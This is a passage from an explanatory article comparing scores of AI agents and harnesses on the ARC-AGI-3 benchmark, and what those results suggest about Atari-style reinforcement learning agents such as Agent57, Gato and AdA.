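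ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports only 30.2% for the model, but the 70-point difference from AVO's score isn't necessarily due to AVO alone. NVIDIA points out that the reasoning settings and test conditions also differed, and ARC Prize's figure comes from the semi-private games. NVIDIA's experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of memory. VISTA, another harness, also completed all 183 levels with Claude Opus 5, using Anthropic's standard coding agent and about 14% more actions than AVO, so AVO's particular design was evidently not essential for finishing the games.

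Models newer than Astra include Claude Fable 5.2, which PYMNTS reports at the top of a widely cited general index. That ranking doesn't show whether the gap between harnesses is closing. Someone would have to run the newer model on ARC-AGI-3 with both harnesses, as ARC Prize did with Astra. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now allows results from either harness, so the comparison should be easier for later models.

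### How much this says about learning on Atari

Reinforcement learning is only one source of these models' ability. OpenAI attributes Astra to its work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. It doesn't say how much each contributed to Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3, so we can't treat the score as the result of a better DQN.

Astra also learns new games differently from Agent57. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, while Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human baseline on Skiing. But Agent57 had to learn to see and act during those frames, and it stored what it learned in its weights. Astra started with knowledge from its earlier training and kept its discoveries about the game in its notes and reasoning. Lake and colleagues wanted machines to have this kind of head start, and Astra's came mostly from data rather than handmade rules.

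This is strong evidence that learned knowledge can replace much of what designers used to supply for a new task. We can infer very little from it about whether an agent that starts from random weights could do without Agent57's novelty rewards or controller. ARC-AGI-3 requires exploration with few rewards, and neither of ARC Prize's two harnesses adds a novelty bonus, but the games are small and predictable, and ordinary people can solve all of them. A model that has already learned how puzzles usually work can use that knowledge to pick actions worth trying, which an untrained Atari agent can't do.

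The other agents in this line are more directly relevant to Atari. Lee and colleagues' 68% figure shows how hard it was to train one network on many Atari games by reinforcement learning. Gato and the decision transformer avoided that difficulty by copying agents that had already done the exploring. XLand and AdA are the closest to Agent57, because they learned from rewards and then coped with tasks they had never seen. Their designers needed a large number of varied tasks to achieve this, and Atari has only a few dozen games.
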